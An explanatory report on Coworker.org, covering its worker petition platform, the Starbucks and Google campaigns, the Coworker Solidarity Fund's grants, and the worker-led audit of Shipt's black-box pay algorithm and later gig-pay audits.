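# Coworker.org: worker organizing against workplace surveillance and algorithmic management

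## What Coworker.org is and how its petition platform works

Coworker.org is a US nonprofit that helps workers, most of them without a union, campaign for changes at their jobs. Jess Kutch and Michelle Miller launched it in 2013 as a website where employees could post petitions to their employers. It has since coached tech workers and given them grants, studied the algorithm that set some gig workers' pay, and researched the companies that sell surveillance tools to employers. Much of this later work concerns algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, with or without a human manager's review. It also concerns bossware, the software and devices that employers use to monitor workers, such as keystroke loggers, location trackers and cameras. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, warns that such systems can enforce punishing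 quotas or penalize workers for taking breaks, and that workers have little power to find out how the systems operate.

Coworker.org's petition site grew out of a failed campaign on Change.org, a petition site open to any cause. Kutch was Change.org's organizing director in November 2011, when Anthony Hardwick, a Target employee in Omaha, posted a petition there against the retailer's plan to schedule shifts late on Thanksgiving Day. Nearly 200,000 people, including Target workers and shoppers, signed within two weeks, and some 150 others started similar petitions, but Target kept its plan. Kutch told More Than Code it bothered her that, although Hardwick had recruited tens of thousands of Target employees, nobody contacted them as Target employees again and Change.org gave them no way to find each other.

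Both founders came out of the labor movement. Kutch had directed online campaigns for the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), and Miller had spent about a decade in labor organizing, much of it recording members' stories for films and teaching material. Kutch has traced the idea for Coworker.org to the Wisconsin protests of early 2011 against a plan to end public workers' bargaining rights. She told an NPR reporter in Michigan Public's *Power Of The Petition* that she was struck by how many of the protesters had never belonged to a union. The organization gives 2013 as its founding year, but Miller said 2012 in an interview with Zafir and Peña in *From Coworkers to Comrades*. The earlier date probably refers to the planning stage, since the two were still looking for someone to build the site in 2012. That year Kutch met Nathan Woodhull, whose company ControlShift Labs supplied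 the software.

### The law behind a workplace petition

Most US employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason or none. The National Labor Relations Act makes an important exception for protected concerted activity, which is joint action by employees over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A petition about schedules counts, for example, if several colleagues sign it. Coworker's *Your Rights as a Petition Creator* advises users to stay protected by acting with at least one other worker, asking for something that would benefit everyone, making only true statements, and not using work time or the company's email.

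Legal protection for workers who petition is limited because it works after the fact. A worker fired over a petition has to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the National Labor Relations Act. A regional office then investigates. If it finds a violation, it may seek a settlement that includes lost wages or take the case to trial. Coworker warns its users that anyone who starts a campaign risks being fired.

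Many workers lack this protection. The NLRB's *Employee Rights Under the NLRA* (2025) lists the workers excluded from the Act, including public-sector employees, farm and domestic workers, airline and railroad employees, most supervisors, and independent contractors. The law treats independent contractors as self-employed, and most US gig workers have that status. An Uber driver can post a petition on Coworker as easily as a barista can, but the Act does not stop Uber from removing the driver from its app for doing so.

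### From a petition to a network

A campaign starts when a worker writes down a demand and identifies the person who could grant it. Kutch considers this half the value of the exercise because the worker has to decide what should change, who can change it and why it matters. The site imposes few limits, but Coworker's *Before You Create a Campaign* prohibits defamation, discrimination, incitement to violence and singling out individuals by name. Coworker allows pseudonyms but advises against them because it believes petitions do better when colleagues openly support them.

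Staff then contact the worker. Miller described the first message as little more than an offer of help. If the worker does not reply, staff may still share a promising petition with people at the same company who have signed an earlier one. Workers who want help get advice on tactics, technical support and coaching for interviews. A separate leadership team does slower work with groups of organizers, which Miller said includes late-night calls and a good deal of conflict mediation.

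Workers who start petitions mostly have to find signatures themselves. Coworker's *Sustaining Your Campaign* suggests employee group chats, Facebook groups and Reddit, and warns against any channel the employer can read, such as the company's Slack. Customers can sign too, which helps embarrass the company but makes the number of signatures a poor measure of support among its staff. Coworker recommends delivering the petition in person, ideally with a local reporter present. If the employer offers to meet some of the petition's demands, the worker who started it decides whether to accept and declare victory.

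Coworker offers better customer service than Change.org, but the main difference is how it uses signatures after a petition. A Starbucks worker who starts a petition today can reach people who signed earlier Starbucks petitions, so even a failed campaign leaves an audience for the next one. This is the fix Kutch wanted after the Target petition. However, Coworker's *Technical Support and Privacy* explains that petitioners can email their supporters through the site but cannot have the addresses, and that the data remain Coworker's property, so workers depend on Coworker to maintain their network.

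Workers can seek an NLRB election to form a union once 30% of them have signed cards or a petition, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Know Your Organizing Rights Toolkit* (2023). If a majority of votes go to the union, the employer must bargain in good faith toward a written contract that binds both sides. A Coworker petition, by contrast, creates no duty to bargain, and an employer that grants a demand can take it back. Workers at New Seasons, a grocery chain in Portland, Oregon, petitioned for better pay early in the pandemic and got a "thank you" bonus, which the company ended in June 2020. More than 7,000 people signed a second petition to restore it. The chief executive replied that the company could not sustain the bonus without government support.

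The duty to bargain does not guarantee a contract either. Starbucks Workers United, the baristas' union, passed 700 stores and 12,000 workers in May 2026, according to The Stand's *Starbucks Workers United organizes 700th store* (2026). In mid-July, more than four years after its first election wins, it was still pressing for its first contract.

### The Starbucks petitions

Coworker has its longest record at Starbucks. In August 2014 the air conditioning broke in the Atlanta store where Kristie Williams worked. Starbucks banned visible tattoos, so Williams and a tattooed colleague had to keep their long sleeves down beside the espresso machine, and the colleague nearly fainted. Williams already knew of Coworker from a scheduling petition that the *New York Times* had mentioned, and on 20 August she posted a petition of her own.

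The log on Coworker's petition *Let us have visible tattoos* (2014) shows 50 signatures that evening, 1,000 by the next afternoon and 10,000 after nine days. Williams asked baristas to post photographs of the tattoos they had to hide. On 8 September she told signers that Starbucks was reviewing the rule and wanted employees' views, and from 20 October the company allowed inoffensive tattoos anywhere but the face and throat. By then the petition had about 25,500 signatures. Estimates of how many came from Starbucks employees range from nearly 14,000 to 15,000. The lower figure comes from a press article of about 2022 that Coworker reposted, and the higher one from Miller in a video for the Ford Foundation.

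Starbucks spokesman Reggie Borges denied that the company had based any policy change on a Coworker petition, and pointed to its surveys, meetings and employee hotline. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, attributed the decision to employee retention and satisfaction and noted that other retailers were also relaxing their rules. But a petition from thousands of employees is evidence about employee satisfaction. The review became public within three weeks of Williams's first post, and 12,000 employees had signed by then, according to Fast Casual's *Starbucks reviewing tattoo policy, launching training program for at-risk youth* (2014). Starbucks may well have been leaning towards the change already, but it is hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

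The later petitions are harder to credit with changes at Starbucks. Baristas petitioned over scheduling, pay and parental leave, and in January 2018 Starbucks announced raises, paid sick leave and longer parental leave together. Tim Newman, who directed Coworker's work with employees, says baristas won the parental leave by petitioning. The announcement came after their campaigns, but a package that large has many possible causes, and there is no equivalent of the three-week sequence of 2014. Ashoka's *Michelle Miller* (2019), a profile from a network that supports social entrepreneurs, counts updated scheduling technology among the baristas' victories, but in June 2019 a post on Coworker's blog complained that Starbucks' new scheduling app was hurting baristas.

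One large petition failed. In 2016 Jaime Prater, a Starbucks barista in California, wrote that short staffing was killing morale, and more than 10,000 self-identified employees signed in under six weeks. Howard Schultz, then chief executive, called him. Prater got back pay the company owed him for a promotion, but by his account Starbucks never dealt with the staffing. Borges disputes that stores were short-staffed at all.

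Each campaign enlarged the list. In 2018 Kutch put the Starbucks network at about 38,000 people, and by 2022 nearly 80,000 baristas had taken some action on the site. These totals are cumulative and turnover in the trade is high, so they overstate how many current employees a new petition can reach. Coworker's *Grounds for Change* (2018) claimed that over 13% of Starbucks' global workforce was "active" on the site. The network's 38,000 people were about that share of the workforce at the time, so "active" seems to have meant little more than having signed up.

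### Did the petitions lead to the union?

In *Meeting the Moment* (2023), Coworker claimed that Starbucks baristas, with its help, had turned the tattoo petition into "a massive wave of unionization". *Workers to the Front* (2024) also describes union efforts as "stemming from early Starbucks petitions". Miller was more careful in her interview with Zafir and Peña. She said there was "some overlap" between the people who signed petitions and those in the union campaigns, and that collective action slowly changes what workers think is possible.

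Independent accounts of the Starbucks union drive begin instead in Buffalo, New York. Restaurant Dive dates the first union talk in Starbucks stores there to 2019 and credits Richard Bensinger, a professional organizer, with a large role. That same year, workers at a local chain, SPoT Coffee, voted to unionize. A legal scholar at the University at Buffalo (2021) said the vote showed that baristas could be organized. By August 2021, the Starbucks campaign had a committee of up to fifty workers from as many as eighteen of the area's twenty stores, according to Common Dreams' *Inside the Countrywide Campaign to Unionize Every Starbucks in America* (2022). Rutgers' *It's not just Starbucks* reports that at least one organizer had taken a job at a Buffalo-area store to unionize it.

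The Starbucks union drive did not spread to other cities through Coworker either. Blanc (2024), in *Worker-led Unionization Sweeps the US*, describes baristas across the country contacting the Buffalo workers after the first win in December 2021, and the Buffalo workers training them over Zoom. New Labor Forum's *High Octane Organizing at Starbucks* (2022) found the same pattern in Boston, where one barista emailed the union after reading about Buffalo, another posted on Instagram, and organizers in Buffalo talked both through the steps. Blanc, a labor scholar at Rutgers, uses Coworker's figures to show how workplace protest surged in March 2020, but doesn't mention Coworker when he explains the Starbucks wave. According to the article that Coworker itself reposted, most of the 150 or so stores that had unionized by then "didn't use Coworker to come together".

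So the strong version of the claim is wrong, or at least nobody has produced evidence for it. Miller's version could still be true. Prater's petition raised a grievance that some workers later gave as a reason for unionizing, and a barista who had seen the tattoo rule dropped might have been more willing to sign a union card. Comparing the stores where many people signed petitions with the stores that later filed for elections would be a fair test. Coworker has the list of signers, but neither of its two posts makes this comparison.

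The clearest link between Coworker and the Starbucks union drive is a petition from workers who already had a union. In 2022 Casey Moore, who had helped organize one of the first Buffalo stores to unionize, and two colleagues used the site to call on Schultz to stop fighting the union and accept a set of fair-election principles. They wanted to reach baristas elsewhere who might be wondering why anti-union flyers had appeared in the back room.

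### The organization since 2023

Kutch and Miller left at the end of March 2023. The staff announced at the same time that they would center the organization's work on Black and Brown workers, especially working-class Black women, and that workers now needed more than "a petition platform or a little bit of coaching". Raland Hatchett, a business consultant, became interim director that May. On 1 May 2024, Coworker's *Rising from the Rank-and-File* (2024) announced that the board had chosen Nur as permanent director. Nur had joined in 2019 as a campaign strategist after organizing domestic workers in North Carolina and fast-food workers for SEIU.

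The public budget figures for Coworker.org come from Ashoka, a supporter that elected Miller a fellow in 2019. Ashoka put the budget at $200,000 in 2013 and $1,454,000 in 2019. Most of the money apparently came from grants, and new funders joined from 2017 because they were interested in organized tech workers. These figures are not from audited accounts or tax filings, and they predate the change of leadership.

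In December 2024 Coworker counted 1.1 million members and more than 2 million signatures over its first decade. Much of its growth came during the pandemic. Blanc cites a 3,800% rise in worker campaigns between February and March 2020, while NPR counted a little over 250 new campaigns from March to October. If the two counts measure the same thing, there were probably fewer than ten campaigns in February.

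Coworker was still inviting people to start petitions in its February and July 2026 newsletters, and its *Starbucks baristas win 700th union election as workers take on corporate bosses* (2026) described doing so as easy. It is less clear how many people did. A page on Coworker's site that spring showed twelve petitions, some evidently written in 2025, with signature counts ranging from 1, for a union at a 3M plant in Minnesota, to 11,307, for safer Amazon warehouses. The four largest had names such as "Amazon Injury Watch" and "Air Travel Safety" where a worker's name would normally appear, and the air travel petition asked the public to stand with air traffic controllers. A Dollar General employee's petition against a four-day return-to-office rule had 2,355 signatures and was much closer to what Williams had done in 2014.

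## Support for tech workers: organizing help and cash grants

Coworker began meeting tech workers in the winter of 2016. Most tech workers had no union and little experience of organizing, and their employers owned the systems they used to talk to each other. A Google engineer's need for help was less obvious than a barista's, since Google staff could criticize management on internal message boards and their median pay was almost $200,000 a year. Coworker offered tech workers training and advice, and its petition site let them collect signatures outside their employers' systems. From the end of 2020, a sister organization, the Coworker Solidarity Fund, also paid them grants. The fund pools donations for workers who organize or face retaliation, much like a union's strike fund.

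The term "tech worker" covered more than engineers. Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Tech workers are organizing. Meet the labor vets whispering in their ears* (2020), an extract from a press article, describes a Coworker campaigner's phone call with Dare Brewer, who sold cars for Tesla in Richmond, Virginia. Tesla had cut sales commissions, and Brewer had started a petition to raise base pay by 15%. Some of Tesla's sales staff had reportedly turned to food pantries.

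### Google in 2018

Google employees ran two separate campaigns in 2018. The first was against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to analyze drone footage. In September 2017 Google signed a contract to work on it, and employees objected through official channels without success. In February 2018 they began circulating an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which gained between 4,000 and 5,000 signatures. On June 1 Google said it would not seek another contract when the current one expired.

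Coworker's documented part in the Maven campaign is small. Tarnoff, a writer and tech worker, interviewed one of the Google organizers, identified by the pseudonym Kim. Kim said that the Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer group, launched a petition on Coworker.org in April 2018 and that workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed it. The coalition confirmed in *When We Organize, We Win* (2018) that the petition was its own. Coworker therefore supplied the website, which was useful because people outside Google could not sign the company's internal letter. Kim thought a later letter from academics had "a massive effect" but made no such claim for the petition.

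The second campaign began in late October 2018, when the *New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package despite a sexual misconduct allegation that the company found credible. On November 1, some 20,000 workers walked out. *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal* (Vanian, 2022) describes one walkout over both Maven and the payout, but Google had conceded on Maven five months earlier, and Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* treats the two campaigns as separate.

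Coworker's role in the walkout is less clear. Ford Foundation's *Core support for Coworker.org* (2018) records a $150,000 grant, approved that July, for helping employee networks at technology companies. Coworker was being paid to do this kind of work by the time of the walkout, but Google does not appear in the grant record. Tarnoff also reports that Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer and activist, brought "a labor group" to the company after a dispute in 2017 to explain employees' legal rights. The group could have been Coworker, but Tarnoff doesn't name it. Fong-Jones later said in a testimonial for Coworker that it had helped the workers with their "existing strategy" and "didn't drive the strategy". The remark is undated and could refer to any of several campaigns, but it fits the record on Maven.

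The walkout mainly changed Google's policy on forced arbitration, a contract term that makes employees take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google first made arbitration optional only for sexual misconduct cases. Two employees, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, thought this was far too little and led a group that lobbied Congress for a national ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019), Google dropped forced arbitration for all full-time employees days before Gupta was due to help introduce the bill.

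Meyer (2019) noted in *Google Will No Longer Force Workers to Arbitrate in Discrimination Cases* that the concession did not reopen settled claims or apply to Alphabet's other companies. Google also did not require the firms that supplied its temporary and contract staff, who made up more than half of its workforce, to do the same. A year after the walkout, Google had still not met most of the protesters' demands. It did let employees bring a colleague to meetings with human resources, but a colleague could attend only twice a year and could not ask questions. The Los Angeles Times credits the arbitration campaign to Google employees and a lobbying group for plaintiffs' lawyers, and does not mention Coworker.

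### The dispute over company email

Google's employees used Gmail and Google Docs to plan the walkout in a few days. At the time, the law gave them some protection for doing so. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the NLRB had ruled that employees who already used their employer's email for work could generally also use it, in their own time, to discuss working conditions. Google filed two briefs asking the NLRB to reconsider that ruling, the second within weeks of the walkout.

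After Bloomberg revealed the briefs in January 2019, Coworker's training director, Calou, and its co-founder, Miller, accused Google on the blog OnLabor of treating organizing as harassment. Employees had spent the spring of 2018 asking the company to moderate its internal forums, where colleagues were harassing people who raised diversity issues. Calou and Miller argued that Google was using that harassment as a reason to weaken the rights of the people who had complained about it. They also pointed out that Google had an outsized influence on the debate because it sells email and office software to other employers.

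Calou and Miller were right that the walkout would have been much harder to organize without company tools. But they went too far in claiming that Google wanted to "entirely eliminate" employees' ability to raise concerns about their own safety. Without *Purple Communications*, employees would still have had the right to protest together, though not the right to use the company's email to do it.

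In December 2019, the Board sided with employers in *Caesars Entertainment*. Employers may now bar staff from using company email for organizing, unless employees have no other reasonable way to communicate. The ban must not single out union or other protected activity. The Board did not restore the earlier rule under President Biden, and the 2019 rule appears to still apply in 2026.

This makes an outside channel more valuable, though employers can interfere with it too. In February 2020, a Coworker campaigner announced that Tesla had blocked Coworker.org on its internal network, according to the article summarized in Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Press*. Tesla's staff could still reach the site on their own phones. The Fund and Coworker both advise against organizing by work email, and the Fund lists a phone or laptop not owned by the company among the things a grant might pay for.

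### The Solidarity Fund

The idea of paying activists came from Google employees. In late 2018 Fong-Jones promised $100,000 for a strike fund if colleagues pledged the same amount, which they did in about three hours, according to *Meet the Google engineer getting its workers ready to strike* (2018). She left Google in early 2019 and put in money from her company stock, $100,000 according to Vanian and $90,000 according to the Los Angeles Times. She did not want to manage a large pool of money alone, so she turned to Coworker. The Fund opened to applicants in December 2020.

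The Fund is legally separate from Coworker and has its own board and fundraising, but some of its leaders have ties to Coworker. The Fund lists Fong-Jones as president and Coworker's co-founder Jess Kutch as secretary. Its executive director, Antonio Aguilera, also holds a senior post at Coworker. The treasurer works for the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization that gave the Fund its largest known donation.

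Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Worker Funds* lists the requirements for a tech grant. Applicants must be at least 18, have a US bank account and a Social Security or taxpayer number, and work or have worked for a tech company, directly or through a contractor, in any job. Warehouse workers and drivers can therefore qualify, but most tech workers abroad can't. Applicants must also be acting with coworkers to improve conditions in the industry. They don't need to have lost a job or gone on strike.

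The application takes 10 to 20 minutes. It has four questions, including what the applicant is demanding and what they have done about it, and each answer is limited to 50 words. Applicants can attach evidence, such as screenshots or social media posts. Staff check eligibility, and a committee of current and former tech activists then helps judge the applications. Applicants hear within two weeks whether they will get a phone interview, and a decision follows within two weeks of the call. The whole process usually takes four to six weeks.

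A successful applicant gets $2,500 in one taxable payment and cannot apply to the tech fund again. The Fund attaches no conditions to the money but suggests uses such as travel or the legal costs of a complaint to the labor board. It doesn't guarantee a grant to everyone who qualifies, because the committee also considers how much money is available and whether the applicant's actions fit the Fund's values, which include "collective liberation from white supremacy, patriarchy, and other systems of oppression".

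By January 2022 the Fund had raised about $550,000 and paid $140,000 to 56 people, according to Vanian, who does not make clear whether the total raised includes $350,000 the Omidyar Network gave to help with startup costs. If it does, donors other than Omidyar and Fong-Jones, who gave $100,000, had contributed only about $100,000. A second fund, for workers at Apple and Netflix, had raised about $54,000 and paid $45,000 to nine people, an average of $5,000 each.

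These sums are small next to an engineer's salary. At Google's median pay in 2019, $2,500 was a little over three days' work. An engineer who applied the day they were fired would have lost between $15,000 and $23,000 in pay by the time the grant arrived. The grant can hardly have made it safe for a software engineer to protest, although it could pay for a first meeting with a lawyer.

The money goes much further for low-paid workers. Jordan Flowers, an Amazon warehouse worker in New York, joined a walkout over pandemic safety in March 2020 and says Amazon fired him for it. Amazon rehired him and called the dismissal an accident. When he applied to the Fund in early 2021, he was on disability leave and struggling to cover rent and the medical costs of lupus. He told Vanian that the $2,500 was crucial to his staying active. The Fund surveys recipients two or three months after payment, and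 publishing the results would give a better idea of what the grants achieve than one satisfied recipient's account.

### The Fund since 2022

The Fund has since spread beyond tech. It opened a Starbucks fund in 2022 and later added others, including one for nurses in Asheville, North Carolina. Another, Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Googlers Emergency Fund*, offers up to $3,000 each to Google workers affected by the firings over Project Nimbus. Under this $1.2 billion contract, Google and Amazon provide AI and cloud services to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 employees after protests against the contract in April 2024 (Alba and Love, 2024, *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest*).

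The Coworker Solidarity Fund's latest totals are more than $900,000 in grants to more than 300 workers. These figures cover all of its funds, so they don't show how much went to tech workers. They are undated and may be a few years old, because they appear beside a count of three funds and the Fund now lists six.

The Fund has much less money than it once had. Grantable's *Coworker Solidarity Fund*, a summary of its tax filings, gives these figures:

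| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,407,695 | $580,887 | $1,150,921 |
| 2023 | $248,133 | $1,072,072 | $295,451 |
| 2024 | $315,977 | $217,384 | $293,386 |

The spending includes running costs as well as grants. Even if all the 2024 spending had gone to workers, it would have paid for only 86 grants of $2,500 across all the funds.

None of the six funds was open in late November 2026, so a tech worker who lost a job for organizing could not apply for a grant. All six were still labeled "Will Reopen Soon", as they had been in August. The tech fund's threshold for reopening is low, at $12,500 in donations, enough for five grants, but the Fund also considers whether its staff and committee have time to review applications. Either donors had not given that much or the Fund lacked the people to distribute it.

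### Can employees still change what AI companies do?

In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (2025), Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Alberta, argues that tech workers now win less often. He says this is because companies retaliate more and sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from workers. He studied worker actions at Google and Microsoft that US newspapers had reported, and consulted current and former activists. Newspapers probably miss some quiet concessions, but they are unlikely to miss one as large as Google's decision to drop Project Maven.

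Abdalla suggests that the movement needs a "radical flank", a more militant group alongside the moderates. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, are more hopeful about the existing movement. They interviewed organizers and concluded that, despite the difficulties, these workers were laying the groundwork for a more resilient movement by building communities and political awareness. Both findings can be true, because a movement can grow while winning less.

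Tech workers organized more in 2026. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, reports that over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a program that records their computer use to train AI models. Meta responded by letting workers pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. More than 600 laid-off Oracle employees signed a joint letter asking for better severance. Oracle said it would accept only individual letters, but nothing happened when the employees sent them. In the UK, Google DeepMind workers voted to unionize in order to resist military uses of AI, but the vote did not itself change any contract.

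Google's staff have done better on job security. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* says the company has offered voluntary exit packages to over 70,000 employees, and credits the union's campaign. Pichai has said Google introduced the packages after listening to employees, which gives the claim some support. The union is still asking for guaranteed severance. In July 2026 it delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). About as many employees signed the Maven letter, when the workforce was less than half its current size.

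Employees can still win changes to their own working conditions, but there is little sign that they can stop an AI contract. Tarnoff's explanation of the Maven victory suggests why. Engineers were expensive to replace and could easily find other jobs, so managers feared bad morale. Emily Mazo, a labor researcher at Columbia University, told Bansal that layoffs since late 2022 have left tech workers feeling much less secure. An engineer who expects to be laid off anyway may be more willing to join a union, but managers have less reason to fear that engineer quitting.

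Neither Bansal nor KQED mentions Coworker. Kaitlin Cort, the organizer who helped the Oracle workers, founded a new group called What We Will. She told Bansal that organizing materials are often not specific to tech. Coworker has been training tech workers for about a decade, so either its materials are not reaching these workers or they do not fit the problems AI has created.

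## The Shipt study: how workers tested a pay algorithm

In 2020 Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, was changing how it paid its workers, whom it calls shoppers. Many shoppers thought they were earning less but couldn't prove it, so Coworker helped a group of them test the pay algorithm.

Shipt's old formula paid shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a $100 order paid $12.50 before tips. Early in 2020 Shipt began moving shoppers to a black-box pay model, a formula the company keeps secret, so workers cannot calculate what a job should pay. Shipt said the new formula paid for "effort", including driving and time in the store, but did not disclose how much each factor counted. Workers in some of the first cities to get it said their hourly earnings had dropped by 15% to 50%, according to Vice's *Target's delivery app workers to be paid by a blackbox algorithm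 nationwide*.

### From screenshots to a text-message tool

Shipt's app let shoppers look at their past orders but not download them. Organizers, including Dallas shopper Willy Solis, asked colleagues for screenshots and typed the payments into a spreadsheet by hand. Some shoppers had hundreds of orders, and the organizers had no practical way to give each of them an analysis of their own pay. Coworker then introduced the organizers to Dana Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, who automated the work.

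*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the resulting tool, the Shipt Calculator. The organizers chose a text-message service over a website because many gig workers don't own a desktop computer. A shopper texted a screenshot of their pay history, and software read each order's value, payment, tip and date. The researchers then calculated what the old formula would have paid. They classed an order as paid under the old formula if the actual payment matched that amount. Otherwise, they classed it as paid under the new one and recorded the difference. For example, a $317.30 order would have paid $28.80 under the old formula, but the shopper got $25.52.

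This is a good test because it compares two payments for the same order, so a shopper who had a month of small orders would not be counted as having lost pay. But the test was only possible because Shipt had published its old formula.

In return for their data, shoppers who had sent in ten orders could text PAY to see how their average pay compared with the old formula, or TIPS to see how much of their income came from customers. METRO gave the average pay in their area, but only if at least ten other contributors worked there, which made it harder to work out what any one person earned.

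On its page for the tool, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0* (2020), Coworker said that shoppers could also delete or download their records. It promised that nobody could trace the data to a shopper and that it would never share a phone number with a third party. The second promise was too strong, because the prototype sent its texts through an outside company, Twilio. Only the researchers had full access to the data. Organizers could export data for their campaign with a password that changed daily, and the download links expired after a few hours. Calacci and Pentland acknowledge that the workers did not own the pooled data.

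### The October 2020 results

Coworker published the first results on October 15, 2020, in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. The database held 6,503 data points from 213 shoppers. According to the post, 41% of shoppers were earning less than they would have under the old formula, by an average of 11% per order. Average pay across all orders had risen slightly.

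The 41% probably describes 94 shoppers rather than all 213. *Bargaining with the algorithm*, Calacci's excerpt from the report behind Coworker's post, gives the same percentage but describes data from 94 workers, who had sent in 3,475 orders since August 20. The analysis may start on that date because Coworker had released a version of the tool that day that fixed its major bugs. If the percentage refers to those 94 workers, it represents about 39 people who lost pay, not 87.

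The excerpt puts the average rise at $0.99 per order. An average can rise while four in ten workers lose, as in this invented example, in which ten shoppers each deliver one $100 order:

| | Old formula | New formula | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shoppers, each | $12.50 | $11.00 | −$1.50 |
| Six shoppers, each | $12.50 | $14.00 | +$1.50 |
| Average of all ten | $12.50 | $12.80 | +$0.30 |

Coworker also warned that things might be getting worse, because 60% of shoppers had earned less under the new formula in the latest week. This is weak evidence of a trend, since Shipt was extending the formula to more than 230 new cities at about that time, which changed the group of shoppers being paid under it.

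### The 2022 paper

In their peer-reviewed paper, Calacci and Pentland analyzed 5,271 orders from 140 workers. By October 2020 the tool had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers, slightly fewer than Coworker had counted, possibly because Coworker's total included orders that organizers had collected by hand. The researchers removed orders that the software seemed to have misread, orders worth over $500 and payments over $55. They also removed anyone who had sent fewer than ten orders. The 61 excluded workers had sent at most seven orders each on average, so most of them probably fell short of that minimum.

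The main result barely changed. The paper puts the share of workers who lost pay at 41% in some passages and 42% in others, and half of them lost at least 10% on average. Almost a third of workers gained, so roughly a quarter must have seen little change. The average worker got $0.57 more per order. The paper reports this as an 8% increase, but $0.57 is only about 4% of $13.58, the average payment under the new formula.

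Calacci and Pentland also estimated hourly pay, counting the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day as one shift. On this measure, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips, and 29% of workers had at least one such shift. In Ohio, where the minimum was $8.70, median pay under the new formula was $7.57 an hour. Shoppers were independent contractors with no right to the minimum wage, so these figures aren't evidence that Shipt broke the law.

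The paper calls its hourly figures "rough approximations". Shift lengths included breaks and time spent working for other apps, which makes hourly pay look lower than it was. But they left out the time spent shopping for the day's first order, and the researchers did not subtract fuel or other expenses, which makes pay look higher. Tips averaged about $10 an order, so many of the shifts below the minimum wage would have cleared it with tips included, although 26% of orders had no tip.

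### How far to trust the result

The comparison with the old formula is convincing for the workers in the study, but it is much weaker evidence about Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. Organizers recruited contributors through online worker forums and presented the tool as part of a campaign. Shoppers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take part, so 41% may well be too high for Shipt as a whole. Still, the contributors can't all have lost pay, because their average pay went up.

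Tips make the losses smaller as a share of income. An 11% cut in Shipt's payment is about 6% of what a shopper earns from an average order with an average tip. Promotions, the bonuses Shipt adds to some orders, are harder to assess because the paper gives no separate figures for them. The study also measured pay per order, so if the new system left a shopper with fewer orders, the tool would not have counted that as a loss.

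The study can't explain why particular workers lost pay. The same people lost pay week after week, and Calacci and Pentland suggest that something about the algorithm "punished certain shoppers over others". They found no link with the state a worker lived in, and pay was the only other information they had about the workers.

The old formula paid more for expensive orders, however easy they were to deliver, and shoppers could choose orders by value. A simpler possibility is that some shoppers had become good at picking expensive, easy orders and would have lost steadily under a formula based on effort, even if the software treated everyone alike. The researchers had the value of every order, so they could have checked whether pay fell most on expensive orders, but the paper reports no such test.

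### Shipt's reply and the protests

Shipt did not dispute the figures in its reply to Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*. Molly Snyder, its chief communications officer, said the new model better reflected the work in each order, such as driving time and the number of products. She added that shoppers saw a pay range with a guaranteed minimum before they accepted an order. Shipt had also said average base pay was consistent overall.

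Shipt was right about the average, as Coworker's own data showed. Drew Ambrogi, a Coworker campaigner who worked on the study, replied that a change that leaves 40% of workers with less money is "not a pay raise", even if others gain. A pay range helps a shopper decide whether to take an order, but it does not let them check whether Shipt has changed the formula.

Shoppers had already protested in July 2020, according to Marketplace's *An algorithm determines gig workers' pay* (2020). Coworker released the October results two days before a planned three-day work stoppage, which was to end with demonstrations at Target's and Shipt's headquarters. The workers' main demand was that Shipt restore the old formula, and there is no evidence that it agreed.

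Calacci made a more modest claim for the campaign in a later article, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2024. In the extracts in Slashdot's *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back*, Calacci writes that the experiment raised awareness of the downsides of algorithmic management and "served as an example for other gig workers". Calacci also writes that the algorithm gave 40% of workers "substantial pay cuts". That overstates the 2022 result, in which only about 20% of workers lost 10% or more.

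### Later audits

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) name the Shipt Calculator as a direct inspiration for their audit of Uber in the UK, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that uses data protection law to obtain workers' records from gig companies. This gave them Uber's own data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, so they didn't need screenshots.

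Uber had introduced "dynamic" pricing in 2023, so drivers' pay no longer depended only on time and distance. The researchers had records from 114 drivers for the year before and the year after the change. Of these drivers, 93 earned less per hour afterwards, counting the time they spent waiting for jobs. Uber said its share of fares had stayed stable. The mean was still 25%, but, as at Shipt, an accurate average hid what had happened to most drivers. The median had risen to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of the more expensive trips.

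The Uber audit had a larger sample than the Shipt study but a weaker comparison. Binns and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as an influx of drivers. They were also missing about a year of data on what passengers paid, because Uber had changed what it recorded in that field.

Calacci later worked on FairFare, a tool that estimates Uber's "take rate", the share of the passenger's fare that the company keeps. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built it with a drivers' union in Colorado (*FairFare*, 2025). A driver links their Uber account once, and a data company called Argyle retrieves their past and future trips. This is much easier than sending screenshots, but drivers have to trust Argyle not to resell access to their data.

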